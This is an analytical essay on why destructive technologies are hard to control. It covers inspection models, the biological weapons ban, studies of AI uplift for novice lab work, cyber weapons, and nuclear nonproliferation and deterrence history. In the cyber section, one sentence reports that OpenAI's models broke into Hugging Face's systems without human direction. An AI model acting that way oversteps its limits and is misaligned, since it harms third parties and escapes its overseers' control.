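In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) formally model inspections. In their model, an agreement lasts only if inspections are good enough to deter cheating but do not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack, or build more weapons, than keep the agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose country B would gain 30 by secretly building a banned weapon and lose 10 if country A caught it. To deter B, A needs more than a 75% chance of catching it, because at 75% B's expected gain (30 × 0.25) equals its expected loss (10 × 0.75). Suppose also that A would lose 20 by attacking B without any inspections, but that inspections reveal B's defenses, cutting this loss by 4 for every 10 percentage points they add to the chance of detection. Once that chance passes 50%, A gains by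 attacking. The two countries therefore can't agree on inspections, since B will refuse any chance of detection above 50% and A will refuse any below 75%.

If every 10 points of detection cut A's loss from attacking by only 1, A would still lose 10 by attacking under perfect inspections, so any chance of detection above 75% would work. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections give away nothing of military value, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The prospects for an agreement therefore also depend on what else the inspectors would see.

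Whether a few groups can control a technology depends on the country as well as the weapon. Inspections reveal fewer secrets in a country with a free press and privately owned plants than in one where the army runs the plants and the government hides its weaknesses. The limit also matters. A rival needs less certainty to enforce a limit of 100 nuclear weapons than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb changes much less when the country already has 100.

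The two requirements conflicted in Iraq. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, Coe and Vaynman argue, it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. American suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had concealed weapons programs before and planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But both countries would have been better off with an agreement that each could trust.

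The same reasoning explains why inspectors concentrate on nuclear material. The reactors and enrichment plants that produce it are usually large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon is smaller, faster work that a government could hide at any military base. If governments allowed everyone to produce the material and banned only the finished weapon, inspectors would have to visit many more sensitive places and would still be less certain of detecting cheating.

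Here is roughly how three technologies compare:

| | Fissile material | Biological weapons | Cyber weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| Large, visible plants | Usually | No | No |
| Skills learned by practice | Yes | Yes, perhaps the main barrier | Yes, but AI can supply many of them |
| Few suppliers | Yes | For some equipment and services | No |
| Little civilian use | Mostly | No | No |
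| High cost of copying | Yes | No, since living things reproduce | No |
| International limits | Yes, with inspections | A ban without inspections | None agreed |

### The biological weapons ban

Biology was once easier to control. Vaynman and Volpe classify it as a niche technology until about 1953, when the molecular biology revolution began. Biotechnology has since spread through medicine, farming and industry. A laboratory that studies a disease to attack people can look much like one that studies it to protect them.

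In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons entirely, but the treaty had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then violated it with a large secret weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the program until 1992. A nuclear weapons program of that size would have been much harder to hide for so long.

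Inspections might not be enough to expose a secret biological weapons program. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its program for years, even though it had to admit United Nations inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, the program came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory only partly explains why the biological ban has no inspections. They give chemical and biological technology the same ratings, because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to distinguish. Yet the 1993 chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections. Trager argues that governments thought chemical weapons were more useful on the battlefield and so cared more about catching cheats. If he is right, the biological ban lacks inspections partly because governments didn't think they were worth the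 trouble, and governments could change their minds if biological weapons came to seem more dangerous.

Trager also thinks the ban has worked better than the Soviet violation suggests. He notes that only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists can't openly admit to working on them. This has probably reduced the weapons' role in world affairs, but nobody can know how many would exist without the ban. Governments may also have lost interest because disease is hard to aim and could spread back to their own people.

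None of this would restrain a group that wanted as many deaths as possible. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had plenty of money and members with scientific training. It tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody that way. The cult did make a nerve gas. In 1995 members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

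Aum could read the scientific literature and buy equipment, so something besides access to information must have stopped it. Many people have taken this as evidence that practical skill protects the world from biological terrorism, but Aum is only one group, it failed 30 years ago, and we can't tell from its failures how close it came to succeeding.

### Is practical skill still a barrier?

AI models now know a great deal about laboratory work. The nonprofit SecureBio has a test of 322 difficult questions about solving practical problems in virology. Leading human experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using AI scored 28%, better than the experts but only about half what the models scored alone. Many of the novices evidently failed to get the right answer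 from the model or did not recognize it. The 28% comes from a very small sample, since the group that took the written and multiple-choice tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had only ten people.

Answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to complete a series of tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They had no teacher and no instructions. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off.

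AI did not help people complete the core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Those with AI did tend to get further before failing, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

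I think the results without AI are at least as important. About one in 15 novices completed the core tasks within two months with only the internet for guidance. They had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain, and these tasks are only part of what an attacker would need to do. Still, if the world's main protection were that attackers lack practical skill, I would hope for a success rate closer to zero.

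The trial also tested models that are now out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was therefore bad information, which better models can fix. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much better advice would change the number of people who finish.

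Experts disagree about how much skill an attacker would need. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under an experienced teacher. If so, AI can give only limited help for now. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that this description mixes easy skills with hard ones. They estimate that a person can learn basic techniques in weeks and how to follow a procedure reliably in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only the basic skills.

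Brent and McKelvey (2025) make another argument against relying on this barrier in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb as evidence that a determined amateur can learn hard practical skills. The example is weaker than it looks because it involves chemistry, and Aum also succeeded at chemistry but still failed at biology.

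While experts still disagreed, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Specialized biology tools have far less protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards on only 3% of 375 such tools, and most of the high-performing tools with high potential for misuse are fully open for anyone to copy.

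I think the need for practical skill still stops most people, but it is a weaker barrier than it was in the 1990s and will probably keep getting weaker. Successful biological attacks remain very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes this partly to the fact that people who want to carry out such an attack seldom have the expertise and resources to do it. AI could make that combination more common even if the number of people who want to attack stays the same.

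Control would then have to depend more on other barriers. According to the analysis summarized in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state program, so other states have to deter that instead. Limiting biological weapons to a few holders may therefore be impossible, since any government with a decent biotechnology industry could build them. Keeping them from individuals who can't be deterred is still possible, but it requires many laboratories and companies to cooperate, whereas nuclear control requires a few governments to guard a few plants.

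### Cyber weapons

Cyber weapons, which are software for breaking into or disabling other people's computers, are even harder to control. They need no special material or factory, and they look like other software. Coe and Vaynman contrast them with warships, which are large and easy to recognize. Governments have discussed limits on cyber weapons but have never agreed on any, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory would predict.

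Many of the holders are not governments. Jeanloz and Stubbs quote former US defense secretary William Perry, who thought that groups outside the law were a bigger problem than states and that even an excellent treaty would leave most of the problem unsolved. Criminals can now buy ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. The Irish Times reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without a person directing them. Victims often struggle to work out who attacked them, which makes threats of retaliation less believable.

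Cyber weapons have been widely available for decades without causing a catastrophe. One reason is that they have done much less damage than a nuclear weapon or a pandemic could. Another is that defenders can repair the flaw an attacker used and restore their systems from backups. This is some evidence that a society can survive a destructive technology nobody controls, provided each attack does limited harm and defense works reasonably well. It is weaker evidence about the future, because AI may find flaws faster than people can repair them. Jeanloz and Stubbs also think an attack that cut off water, food and power across a large region for weeks could plausibly cause tens of thousands of deaths.

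Cyber weapons can also destabilize a standoff between states that keep their nuclear weapons under tight control. If someone broke into a nuclear power's warning or command systems during a crisis, its leaders might think that a rival was preparing a first strike, even if the intruder was a criminal group with no interest in starting a war. Jeanloz and Stubbs therefore want governments to separate their nuclear systems from their other military networks and to agree never to attack each other's nuclear systems.

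## How did the Cold War powers limit the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons ought to be one of the easier destructive technologies to control, since a bomb needs scarce material that usually comes from large plants. But the United States kept its monopoly for only four years, and for 25 years after that a determined government could buy much of what it needed to build a bomb. Controls became effective only after the United States and the Soviet Union began working together to keep other countries, including their own allies, from getting nuclear weapons.

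### The four-year monopoly

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain relied on secrecy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, did not tell most of its workers what they were making. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would share information about the bomb with a third country unless the other consented.

The United States and Britain also tried to control the supply of raw material for bombs. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium around the world, along with thorium, another possible source of bomb fuel. The richest known uranium ore was in the Belgian Congo, and the Trust soon contracted to buy it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union had so little good ore that it might need 20 years to build a bomb.

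The Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb. Rich uranium ore is rare, but a government that wants a bomb badly enough will pay to process poor ore, which is common. The Soviet Union put conscripts and prisoners to work in mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. In 1945 its scientists also found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which they used in their first reactor.

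Secrecy also failed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was a close copy. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so better security would probably have extended the American monopoly only until about 1951. The most valuable secret was that a bomb would work, and the United States revealed it by dropping two of them.

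Before the first Soviet atomic test, the United States offered, on certain conditions, to give up its nuclear monopoly. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public power official, proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from the uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Inspectors would not have to tell peaceful plants from military ones, which can be difficult, because any such plant run by a country would break the rules.

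Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, which would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted every bomb destroyed before controls were agreed, which would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

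*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) attributes the failure to US-Soviet rivalry, which left little room for a joint scheme. This explanation fits the conflict between inspection and secrecy described earlier, because the Soviet Union was closed and weaker and had a lot to hide.

From 1946, American law also barred further sharing of nuclear information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bomb during the war. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) treats this as early evidence of how much the United States cared about nonproliferation, even when dealing with its closest ally. Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952.

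### A buyer's market

By the early 1950s Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew enough to build reactors and were willing to sell them. The superpowers could not stop this trade, so they joined it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear help to countries that promised not to build weapons, and the Soviet Union soon began a similar program. Each hoped to influence the programs it supplied and worried that the other would sell less carefully. In 1957 they helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that countries used such help peacefully, but many governments did not have to let its inspectors in.

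Gheorghe's study of India shows how a buyer could take advantage of this. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's program, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later told the Americans what the Soviet Union was offering. Britain, afraid of falling behind France and the United States, provided the design for India's first reactor. Canada sold India a second reactor. The United States supplied heavy water for it and later provided technology for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. India refused international inspections of these imports. It produced its first plutonium in 1964 and used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

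Sellers can end up in this position even if none of them wants India or anyone else to have a bomb. Suppose two exporters compete for a contract worth 10. If both require inspections, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 5. If only one requires them, the other wins the contract, but the buyer later builds a bomb, a harm to each exporter equal to a loss of 4. The winner ends up with 6 and the loser with −4. If neither requires inspections, the buyer also builds a bomb, and each exporter can expect 5 − 4, or 1. Each exporter therefore does better by not requiring inspections, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both required them.

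More exporters make the problem worse. With five, each gets only 2 if all are strict, while the first to stop being strict still gets 6. The penalty for doing so therefore has to exceed 4, whereas a penalty slightly above 1 is enough to keep two exporters strict.

Some governments also helped others get the bomb on purpose. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and the data to make more. It went back on that promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year, but they had already taught the Chinese a great deal, and China tested a bomb in 1964. France agreed in 1957 to build Israel a reactor at Dimona, with an underground plant for separating plutonium, and Israel had a bomb by about 1967.

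The United States was also inconsistent. In the late 1950s it began to share control of some nuclear weapons with its European allies, partly to keep them from building their own. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a set of reviews of work on nonproliferation, the historian Leopoldo Nuti notes that members of Congress who inspected the European bases in 1960 found American control of some weapons dangerously weak.

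Officials expected the bomb to keep spreading. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might have it within a decade, according to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021). A Defense Department memo from that February predicted only eight more, on the grounds that cost, lack of military need, moral pressure and the hope that others would abstain might hold many countries back.

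### Why the superpowers changed course

Ireland and other countries had been calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1950s, but the superpowers began drafting one only in the mid-1960s (Gibbons, 2021). They had other options, such as attacking China's nuclear program, which American officials considered but decided against.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers could have had a nonproliferation treaty a decade earlier but still saw advantages in letting some of their own allies have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds after seeing that, with the bomb, France became far less cooperative within the Western alliance and China became an open rival of the Soviet Union.

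Nuti doubts that this was the main reason. He points instead to the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States, which made any war in Europe far more dangerous for Americans, and to Soviet fear of a West German bomb. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that the treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Consistent with this, the Soviet Union didn't criticize India's test in 1974. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India looked useful against China.

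These accounts can both be partly right, but Nuti's evidence suggests that the superpowers objected most to new nuclear states that could drag them into a war, and had no general objection to proliferation. *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of the treaty's prospects, adds that once both superpowers had secure retaliatory forces, neither could expect to gain by helping another state get the bomb. If so, the stable standoff between them made it easier to control the spread of nuclear weapons, and that control also helped keep the standoff stable.

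### Treaty, inspectors and suppliers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, but they must accept IAEA inspections. Many governments have long resented these unequal terms.

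Inspectors work largely by accounting. A country reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare those records with what they find. They use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits. According to an essay in Squassoni's collection, by 2021 the IAEA had never concluded that a country had taken plutonium for a bomb from a power reactor under its inspection. This record is weaker evidence about secret plants, which are the harder problem.

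The Non-Proliferation Treaty looked fairly weak at first. Only 57 states had joined by the end of 1970. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary without stopping anyone from crossing it. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the CIA thought ten more countries had both the means and the motive to follow.

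In 1975 the superpowers brought the main nuclear exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany joined reluctantly, under American and Soviet pressure. The group's rules, adopted in January 1976, focused on two kinds of plant that produce bomb material: enrichment plants, which concentrate the useful part of uranium, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Members were to refrain from selling either kind to countries that did not have them. They could still sell reactors under inspection, since a reactor alone does not give a country separated plutonium. This let the exporters keep most of their business, which probably made the rules easier to accept.

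South Korea was an early test of efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It had relied on American protection, but in 1969 President Nixon began to reduce American forces abroad and told allies to do more for their own defense. President Park Chung-hee responded by seeking the means to build a bomb at short notice. He approached Canada for a reactor and France for a reprocessing plant. American analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

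The United States first offered South Korea a share in a multinational reprocessing center, then saw that this gave South Korea another seller to bargain with. American officials went to the other sellers instead. France agreed to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant if someone compensated it, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactor unless South Korea dropped the French plant. The United States also threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 but did not fully give up its nuclear weapons ambitions until about 1981.

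The Soviet Union had similar trouble with Romania, which wanted reactors and a reprocessing plant from the West. In March 1967 Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country was not planning to build nuclear weapons because it lacked the ability, and added, "If it could, it probably would."

Each superpower could also protect other states, which had less need for a bomb if they were confident it would defend them against the other superpower (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). When prevention failed, the United States tried to limit the consequences. According to research discussed in Maddux's forum, it reached understandings with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan that they would not test a bomb or announce that they had one. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, however, American officials needed Pakistan's help. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that they still objected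 to its nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being."

### American policy, collusion or a cartel?

In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that American treaties, alliances, sanctions and threats of attack were part of one long effort to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. Historians once tended to treat these measures as separate policies. The United States directed the effort at friends as well as enemies, and Gavin thinks it mattered about as much to American foreign policy as containing the Soviet Union or promoting open markets.

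His evidence is strongest on how many tools the United States used and how often it pressed its own allies. It is weaker on how consistently the United States acted, since it made an exception for Pakistan. In his account, the United States wanted to protect itself from attack and keep its freedom of action. A country with a bomb can deter the United States, so American leaders could have opposed the bomb's spread even if Waltz was right that the spread makes war less likely. The effort both superpowers put into control is therefore poor evidence that more nuclear states would make the world less stable.

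Coe and Vaynman explain that American pressure alone would not have been enough, because the Soviet Union could have supplied a country that wanted a bomb after the United States cut it off. The United States would then have lost a friend without stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, so the two powers had to act together. They also needed most countries to comply willingly, because forcing all of them would have been too great a burden.

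Suppose that 30 states could build a bomb. Five want one regardless, and the other 25 would rather not build one as long as their neighbors don't. Stopping one state takes 10 units of effort, and the superpowers are willing to put in 60. They can stop the five, which takes 50. But if they let the five go ahead and the other 25 then change their minds, stopping all 30 would take 300, and the superpowers would give up. Coercing five states therefore keeps all 30 from building a bomb, but only because the other 25 are willing to abstain.

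Coe and Vaynman tested their theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. As the theory predicted, the superpowers pressed reluctant states to join, responded together to suspicious activity, and did not offer support to each other's offenders. They conclude that the system substantially reduced proliferation, although earlier studies had found otherwise. Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman treat all periods alike, even though both superpowers ignored some programs for years before opposing them, and opposed others before ignoring them. The superpowers might also have reacted similarly because their separate interests happened to coincide.

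Gheorghe focuses on the sellers of nuclear technology. She argues that great powers can organize these sellers into a cartel only if the rivalry between the powers is mild or one of them dominates. She compiled a history of the nuclear trade covering 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, and compared it with the dates when states got the bomb.

| Period | Relations between the great powers | Control of sales | States that acquired the bomb |
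|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two powers, intense rivalry | Weak | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Two powers, milder rivalry | Strong | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One dominant power | Very strong | 1 |

Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the cartel formed, and later sales came with strict inspections. South Africa gave up its weapons in the last period, so the number of nuclear-armed states was nine at both the start and the end of that period.

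The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only ten cases. If each of the ten had been equally likely to get the bomb in any of these 70 years, there would be about an 8% chance that at least seven would get it in the first 30. The first period also includes the states that were most able to build a bomb and in several cases most eager for one. They would probably have built one first under any rules, so some slowdown was likely even without a cartel.

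Gheorghe's case studies are better evidence than her totals because they show what buyers asked for and why sellers refused. India and South Korea both tried to play sellers off against one another. India succeeded in the 1950s, but South Korea failed in the 1970s, after the sellers had started to coordinate. Coordination may not fully explain the different outcomes, because South Korea also depended on the United States for its defense and India did not.

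She describes relations after 1974 as mild, but the superpowers were on very bad terms in the early 1980s. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, whom she quotes, says they still ran the suppliers group together without interruption. Hostile powers can apparently keep a cartel going, though starting one may be harder for them.

### How much did control achieve?

According to *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017), 31 countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. Seventeen started weapons programs (sixteen, according to another summary of the paper), and ten acquired weapons. Nine still have them, because South Africa dismantled its own.

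Of the 22 countries that explored nuclear weapons but have none today, 14 never started a program. Some may have expected sanctions or trouble finding a supplier. Others probably decided that a bomb was not worth the money or the danger. Of the 17 countries that did start a program, ten (59%) got the bomb. That is a mediocre record for a system meant to stop determined states, but six of the ten succeeded before the treaty took effect.

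The later record is better. Gheorghe counts twelve countries that, between 1975 and 1980, wanted the bomb, wanted the ability to build one quickly, or already had that ability. Only three countries have acquired the bomb since 1974, so at least nine of the twelve never did.

How much nuclear controls appear to have achieved depends on which 1963 forecast is the baseline. Six more countries have acquired the bomb since then: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is 19 fewer than Kennedy's upper figure but only two fewer than the Defense Department's, although it took more than 40 years. If the department's analysts were right that most countries would not want a bomb enough to pay for it, the controls had less to prevent.

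Security guarantees affected demand for nuclear weapons. South Korea sought a bomb when American protection seemed to be weakening, and interest there has grown again since North Korea developed missiles that can reach the United States. In April 2023 the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters in return for a renewed commitment not to build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues see this as the United States giving more for the same result. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, classify possible nuclear states by how serious a threat each faced, its strength relative to its enemies, and how well an ally protected it, none of which depends directly on who sells reprocessing plants.

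The effect of norms, or shared beliefs about what a respectable country does, is harder to measure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but a country that never wanted a bomb loses little by promising not to build one. Iraq and Libya did want one, and the promise alone did not stop them from running secret programs while they were members.

Technical difficulty also stopped some programs. Libya bought enrichment equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but much of it was still in crates when Libya gave up its program in 2003. Control and difficulty are linked, however, because a country that can buy a complete plant with training avoids the problems that stop one working from stolen drawings and smuggled parts.

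Civilian nuclear power spreads much of the knowledge needed to build weapons. But *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that it also makes a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more damaging to a country that breaks the rules, because a government that depends on foreign fuel for its electricity has more to lose. The study attributes both effects largely to the policies of governments that had feared reactors would lead to bombs.

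A rough estimate can start with the countries where outside pressure seems to have changed the result. Anderson and colleagues name West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among those that the United States coerced or persuaded into giving up their programs. Doubling that number to allow for Romania and less well documented cases gives eight of the 22, or a little over a third. The true share could be much smaller if those governments would have stopped anyway, or much larger if Coe and Vaynman are right that each new nuclear state would have led its neighbors to reconsider.

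The Cold War powers limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly through protection and threats, which reduced governments' willingness to build them but not their ability. Enrichment technology still spread, and Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all have enrichment plants but no bombs. *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin, 2019) describes a range of positions between having no nuclear ability and having a secure arsenal. The superpowers kept the number of armed states low while a larger group came within reach of the bomb, but this depended on inspectors who could give a warning and on powerful states that would act on it.

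### Can the great powers cooperate again?

Control on these terms now requires three great powers to agree. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) argues that the United States, Russia and China could revive their cooperation even though Russia and China now shield Iran and North Korea from pressure. Petrovics wrote the brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint.

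The argument rests on self-interest rather than goodwill. If Russia and China let their partners get nuclear weapons, they may face them in Japan, South Korea or Poland. Sanctions would be cheaper for the United States and more effective if their targets could not turn to Russia or China. Petrovics also points out that the powers reached many past agreements when relations were bad. The NPT dates from the Vietnam War, and Hibbs's account of the suppliers group also supports this point.

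Petrovics recommends starting with small steps, such as better hotlines, and accepting a Russian offer to keep the limits of New START, the last treaty on the two largest arsenals, for a year after its term ended in February 2026. The United States, Russia and China would then hold talks aimed at equal limits on particular warheads or delivery systems. Equal limits would be hard to agree on because China has far fewer weapons than the other two, so it would have to build up to a high limit or persuade them to accept a low one. Petrovics also notes that the United States plans for superiority over Russia and China combined, and three rivals cannot each match the other two combined.

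McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, was less hopeful, calling the prospects for American cooperation with Russia or China "very dim" in the near future, though not permanently. The United States has also lost much of its influence as a seller. It supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors whose construction began between 2000 and the early 2020s, while Russia and China supplied 19, according to Anderson and colleagues. In 2014 Vietnam gave the United States only a nonbinding statement that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms. India had used rival offers in the same way 60 years earlier. A cartel that Russia and China did not enforce would now leave out the largest sellers.

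The Soviet Union cooperated in the 1960s largely because it feared a West German bomb, which the United States could help prevent. China may come to see a Japanese or South Korean bomb the same way. But the nuclear exporters organized only after India had tested a device made with their help, and the three powers may likewise wait until another country has the bomb or is very close to it.

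## Was the Cold War peace due to deterrence or to luck?

The United States and the Soviet Union kept nearly all the world's nuclear weapons to themselves by limiting the spread of the bomb. If a small number of holders is enough to make a standoff safe, theirs should have been safe. They never went to war with each other, but that could be because deterrence worked, because neither side wanted a war anyway, or because several dangerous accidents happened to end well.

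### The long peace

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis described the decades since 1945 as a "long peace." He wrote that the Cold War had produced the century's longest period of stability among the great powers (quoted in International Policy Digest). According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015), Gaddis attributed this partly to nuclear weapons and partly to other causes, such as the simplicity of a world with two dominant powers. Waltz (1990) went further in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, calling the weapons "a tremendous force for peace."

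The length of the peace is weak evidence for either view. It had lasted 46 years when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, but Europe's great powers had also gone 43 years without fighting one another before 1914, when there were no nuclear weapons. If great powers would fight about twice a century without deterrence, or with a 2% chance each year, a 46-year peace would happen by luck about 39% of the time.

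The better evidence is how leaders behaved and what they feared. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis argued that a nuclear war would differ from earlier wars in three ways: it would be far more destructive, it would ruin both sides, and it could do so within days or even hours. Leaders who understood this had good reason to be cautious, and they mostly were. Kennedy settled the Cuban missile crisis with a compromise instead of pushing the Soviet Union as hard as he could, and over the next 25 years the superpowers had at most one more severe crisis, in 1973.

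Jervis was replying to the political scientist John Mueller, who argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the postwar world might have turned out much the same without the bomb. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. The only two countries able to start a new world war had won the last one and were largely satisfied with the result. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism, but they preferred revolution and subversion to a major war. Both governments believed a small war between them could easily grow into a huge one.

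Mueller thought that American industry alone would have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Stalin knew what the American economy could do, because during the Second World War the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 1,966 locomotives while fighting Germany and Japan. Even if his army had reached the Atlantic, he could not have stopped the United States from mobilizing for years and then counterattacking. Mueller thought nuclear war would be worse than another world war, as jumping from the 50th floor is worse than jumping from the 5th, but that almost anyone who enjoys life would avoid both.

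Jervis's best reply was that leaders who start conventional wars often don't expect them to be devastating. Germany defeated France in weeks in 1940, and Israel won its 1967 war in six days. A government that thinks it has found a way to win quickly may take the risk, and without nuclear weapons each superpower would have kept looking for such a way. A conventional war also leaves time to stop before the losses become unbearable. The winner may even think the war was worth fighting. Jervis suggests the Soviet Union may have felt this way about the Second World War, despite its enormous losses.

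This makes it likely that nuclear weapons reduced the chance of a deliberate attack. But if Mueller is right about how satisfied both countries were, that chance was fairly low even without them, and deterrence had less to prevent. The years before 1949 also support his case. Only the United States had the bomb then, yet it did not try to drive the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe, so something other than nuclear retaliation must have restrained it.

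Statistical comparisons have not settled the matter. Steward's *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* reviews two studies comparing pairs of nuclear states with pairs of non-nuclear ones. The political scientist Robert Rauchhaus estimated that the non-nuclear pairs were between 893,000 and 8.5 million times as likely to go to war. Those numbers are not believable. They arise largely because a standard statistical model pushes the estimated probability of an event toward zero if it never happens in one group. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller corrected for this and found that non-nuclear pairs were 1.6 times as likely to go to war, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 30. When they counted one small conflict between nuclear states as a war, the estimate fell to about 0.5, which would make nuclear pairs about twice as likely to go to war.

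### The unstable early years

More specifically, deterrence theory predicts a greater risk of war in the years before both sides had secure retaliatory forces. From the first Soviet test in 1949 until about the mid-1960s, at least one superpower could hope to destroy most of the other's weapons in a surprise attack. The weaker side therefore had reason to fear an attack and to fire early, while the stronger side had reason to attack before it lost its advantage.

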